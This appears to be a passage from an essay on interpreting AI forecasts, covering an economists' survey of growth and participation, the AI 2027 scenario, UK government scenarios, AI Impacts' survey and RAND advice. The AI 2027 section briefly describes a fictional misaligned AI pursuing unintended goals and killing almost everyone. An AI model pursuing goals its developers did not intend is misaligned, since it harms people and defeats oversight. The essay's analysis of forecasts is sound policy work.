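The economists' forecast of 2.5% is higher than most government and private forecasts, which are around 2%. One of these, CBO's, assumes current law, whereas the economists could take into account any new laws they expected. The gap between their forecast and CBO's may therefore reflect expected policy changes as well as greater optimism about AI.

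### Ten million lost jobs

The study's most quotable finding is probably that rapid AI progress could mean 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. Karger and colleagues derived this number from the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The economists forecast a 2050 rate of 59.2% under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. In a population of about 270 million, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million people, which the researchers rounded down. They warn that the figure doesn't isolate AI's effect, because worlds with rapid progress probably differ from those with slow progress in other ways too.

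Policy could be one of those differences. The economists estimated that paying every adult $1,000 a month would lower participation by two percentage points in 2030, mainly because some people would choose to stop working. Some respondents thought that rapid progress would make such a basic income inevitable. If everyone had assumed a basic income under rapid progress and nobody had assumed one under slow progress, and its effect were the same in 2050, it would explain two of the 4.2 points, or more than five million people. Those people would have left work because a policy allowed them to, rather than because a machine had taken their jobs. We can't tell from the published medians how many respondents reasoned this way.

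The same survey handles policy much better in its direct questions about policy. The researchers described six policies and asked what each would do to growth and participation, how likely the United States was to adopt it by the end of 2026, and whether it should do so. They told respondents to ignore the political conditions that might lead to a policy's adoption, so the answers are close to intervention forecasts. The table's ranges cover the economists' 2030 estimates both with and without the assumption of rapid progress, and "points" means percentage points.

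| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Chance of adoption by end of 2026 | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1 to +0.2 points | +0.5 to +1 point | 10% | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | None | None | 10% | 62% | 64% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | None | −2 points | 0.4% | 37% | 48% |
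| "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | +0.2 to +0.3 points | None | 15% | 56% | 45% |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | None | None | 7% | 31% | 55% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | None | +1 to +2 points | Under 1% | 14% | 57% |

The last two columns belong to the preference layer, and readers could not infer them from the expected effects. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, yet they liked it least. Most supported better unemployment insurance although they expected it to change neither growth nor participation, and some valued it as a way to stabilise society. Readers need both the expected effects and the levels of support to see which policies these economists favour and to avoid overestimating what the popular ones achieve.

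Respondents compared each policy with a United States that adopts none of the six by the end of 2026. This condition still allows other policy responses. Congress could introduce a basic income in 2027, so even the no-policy forecasts for 2050 may include one. The condition also doesn't exclude a pause in AI development or compulsory safety testing, because neither is among the six policies. With none of the six, economists expected growth of 3.0% under rapid progress, compared with 3.3% in the main forecast. It would be wrong to attribute the 0.3-point difference to expected policies, because economists gave none of the six more than a 15% chance of adoption by the end of 2026.

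### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, until late 2027, when its researchers find evidence that their most advanced AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it because China is close behind, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut it down, bring in outside researchers and build a more transparent system. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

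The authors write that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", though many readers take the slowdown ending for their advice. They first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most likely continuation, and then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They don't endorse many of the choices the characters make in either ending. The group recommended a verified slowdown in separate documents in 2026.

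The difference between the endings also isn't a forecast of what slowing down would achieve. The group acknowledges that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers can align AI, so the endings differ both in the committee's decision and in how hard alignment turns out to be. To isolate the effect of the decision, the group would have to write two more endings, one in which the committee slows down and alignment proves hard, and one in which it races ahead and alignment proves easy. The International Energy Agency's scenarios had the same weakness.

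The scenario also includes many reactions, among them Chinese espionage, American government involvement and a leak to the press, while the later updates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible" and so leave out slowdowns. Some of the difference between 2027 in the scenario and a date in an update may therefore come from this change in assumptions rather than from new evidence about AI.

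To turn a date of this kind into an unconditional forecast, a ministry has to add its own estimates of how likely a slowdown is and how much difference it would make. Suppose forecasters give a 70% chance that an Automated Coder exists by the end of 2028 if progress is as fast as feasible. The ministry thinks there is a 40% chance of a substantial slowdown, in which case the chance of an Automated Coder by then would be only 20%. Its unconditional forecast is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If it used the 70% directly, it would be assuming that nothing, including its own policies, would slow progress.

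Headlines are usually too short to include such conditions. The "likely" in the title of the group's November 2026 update is a different claim from "likely if nothing slows it down", and the difference matters most to readers who could do so.

### Five futures without a British response

The Government Office for Science starts from three technological trajectories and divides two of them according to how people and institutions cope:

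| AI progress by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, little economic gain, most harms contained |
| Slows | Open Frontier | Wide adoption, considerable job losses, many harms not contained |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | Labour markets adapt, international standards hold, the economy booms |
| Continues | Transformation Economy | Widespread job losses, with most profits going overseas |
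| Takes off | Take-Off | Strong growth, widespread job losses, severe risks from misaligned AI |

None of the scenarios includes any UK government policy intervention. This makes sense for testing policies, for the same reason that CBO leaves future tax cuts out of its baseline. If a British programme were already in the scenarios, it would seem to achieve very little when tested against them.

But the scenarios do include the actions of other governments and companies. Augmented Growth depends on other countries agreeing to international standards, and Take-Off depends on developers neglecting safety in a race. "No intervention" therefore applies only to the British government. A Treasury official who used the job losses in Transformation Economy to predict spending on benefits would assume that other governments and companies respond to AI for four years while the British government does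 nothing.

The phrase also leaves some doubt about existing British policy. Literally, a world without any intervention has no redundancy pay or data protection law. The phrase presumably means no new intervention, but a department that uses the scenarios should write down which existing laws and announced plans it has assumed. Otherwise, two departments could test policies against the same scenario and get results that aren't comparable.

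The biggest mismatch concerns prediction. The report says that its scenarios are "not predictions" and that their likelihood is outside its scope, but its key findings include several forecasts, such as that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that a few large companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI. These forecasts may well be right, but they have no probabilities attached, and readers could easily assume that the scenarios support them.

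The scenarios can't do that, because nobody chose them for being likely. The original 2023 set began with five important uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. The scenario writers removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps this approach with six uncertainties. If adoption rises in every scenario, that shows what the scenario writers and experts considered plausible or worth discussing, but it isn't independent evidence that adoption will rise.

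Readers may also mistake the number of scenarios of each kind for a sign of how likely that kind is. Two of the British report's five scenarios have slower progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, which would suggest probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. But the report could have included three versions of the take-off without changing anyone's view of its likelihood. The percentages are close to the 39%, 47% and 14% that the economists in the American study gave to slow, moderate and rapid progress, but this is a coincidence, and the two studies define their categories differently. Rapid progress in the American study requires capable household robots, for instance, while the British take-off concerns cognitive tasks.

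Preferences enter mainly through the choice of what to vary and describe. The paper describes profits going overseas as a concern, and this matters more to a British official than to an American one. According to the paper, the scenarios were also chosen to stretch policymakers and challenge their assumptions. That is a good reason to include an uncomfortable future, but it is a judgement about what officials need to hear and should not affect the probability given to that future.

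### A survey that assumes science is not disrupted

AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption".

A nuclear war would clearly be such a disruption. A treaty that paused the training of advanced AI is a harder case. Some respondents may have excluded it as a disruption to science, while others may have allowed for it as ordinary regulation. An economic slump that cut research budgets is similarly ambiguous. The 2047 forecast therefore combines answers that allowed for policy reactions with answers that didn't, and a reader can't separate them. Listing a few events in the question and specifying whether each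 one counts could have avoided this.

The survey's other famous number, researchers' median date of 2116 for the "full automation of labour", causes a bigger misunderstanding. It is 69 years later than the first date, and readers can mistake that gap for the time that employers, unions and governments will take to adopt AI once it is technically ready. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was drafted mainly by language models under human direction, read it this way when they write that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability.

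But in both cases respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The questionnaire defined labour as fully automated when machines *could* be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, it is hard to see why machines that can do every task would take another 69 years to become able to do every job. More likely, people answer differently when they think about occupations. Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

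So neither date is a forecast of employment. A labour ministry that planned for a 69-year delay between capability and job losses would be relying on a reaction layer that the survey doesn't contain. The dates also change between surveys. In a single year, the median for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

The survey asked about preferences separately. It asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The survey told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that less careful competitors would catch up, so the answers are weak evidence of whether researchers would support a pause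 by one country or company.

"Current speed" also meant the speed of 2023. If progress has accelerated since then, as METR's time horizons suggest, a respondent who was content with the pace in 2023 might now prefer a slower one without having changed their mind. A survey that repeats the question should describe the pace in numbers.

### RAND's case for conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues suggest combining their recommended conditional questions with scenario planning. They think this will probably need coordination by senior officials, because agencies rarely do it of their own accord.

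The British scenarios and the American survey would complement each other well in such a process, because the scenarios would supply a detailed setting for questions that produce numbers. A labour ministry could ask forecasters what youth employment would be in 2030 under Transformation Economy, with and without a wage subsidy, and then ask the same about Slow Burn. It should also copy the American survey's instruction to ignore how the policy came to be adopted, so that the answers are close to intervention forecasts.

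The RAND report also advises planners to worry less about precise probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think officials should treat advanced AI the same way. This is good advice for deciding whether to have a plan, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on one.

Suppose a retraining network costs $3 billion and would save $20 billion if AI progress were rapid, but nothing otherwise (invented figures). It is worth building if the chance of rapid progress is above 15%. The median economist in the main survey put that chance at 10%. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, asked about the same scenarios, and its median economist said 20%. The two groups contained different people and answered at slightly different times, so neither estimate is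 obviously right. Whether to build the network depends on which estimate is closer to the truth, and scenario planning cannot settle that.

### A one-page template

A forecaster can prevent most of these misreadings by publishing a short table beside the headline. The table below can be used for any forecast with a measurable outcome. Its right-hand column gives the economists' forecast of US labour force participation in 2030, from Karger and colleagues.

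| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Outcome and source** | Share of US adults in the labour force at the start of 2030, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| **Forecasters and dates** | 60 economists, October 2025 to February 2026 |
| **Unconditional forecast** | 61.0%, down from 62.6% in January 2025; 80% range of 57% to 65% |
| **Trend assumption** | AI capabilities at the end of 2030: 39% slow, 47% moderate, 14% rapid |
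| **Policy assumption** | None stated; each economist used their own expectations |
| **Reactions and their chances** | By the end of 2026, from 0.4% for a basic income to 15% for a government project to speed up AI; no chances given for later years |
| **Conditional forecasts** | 61.5% if progress is slow, 59.3% if it is rapid |
| **Intervention forecasts** | Retraining adds 0.5 points and a basic income subtracts 2, compared with none of the six policies by the end of 2026 |
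| **Effect of publication** | Not estimated |
| **Preferences** | 72% of economists favour retraining and 37% a basic income |
| **Left out** | Pauses, safety laws and other policies that would slow AI |
| **Scoring** | Use the official figure for January 2030; score a scenario's forecast only if an expert panel judges that the scenario occurred |
| **Sentence to quote** | "Economists expect 61% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030, allowing for the policy responses they consider likely" |

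The sentence meant to be quoted deserves as much care as the numbers, since it is the only part most readers will see. It has to include the condition the forecast depends on, because a journalist who copies the sentence is unlikely to add it.

The economists did not give a probability that the United States would adopt a basic income after 2026, although this could matter a great deal for their forecast of 55.0% participation in 2050 under rapid progress. Suppose they expected 56.5% without a basic income and 54.5% with one, and gave it a 75% chance. The average would be 55.0%. It would be the same if they expected 55.2% without a basic income and 53.2% with one, and gave it a 10% chance. They expect 59.2% under slow progress, so without a basic income, rapid AI progress would lower participation by 2.7 points in the first case and 4.0 in the second. Two more questions in the survey would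 have shown which case is closer to what the economists believe.
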